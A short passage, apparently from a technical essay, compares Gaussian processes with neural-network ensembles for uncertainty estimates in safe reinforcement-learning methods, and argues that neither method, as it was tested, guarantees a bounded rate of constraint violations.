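Replacing the GP with an ensemble also loses less than it seems to. A GP with the proven constants would come with a guarantee, but neither ActSafe nor SBSRL used those constants, even on a pendulum, and SOOPER's published experiments don't use a GP. In practice the choice is between a GP with tuned margins and an ensemble with tuned margins. The GP still has the advantage that its standard deviation returns to the prior value far from the data, where five networks may all make the same wrong prediction.

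These theorems, as implemented, do not establish a failure rate, and neither do three, five or 25 runs without a violation. An engineer who needs at most one violation in a thousand runs, or a limit that holds in every episode, cannot get that guarantee from either.
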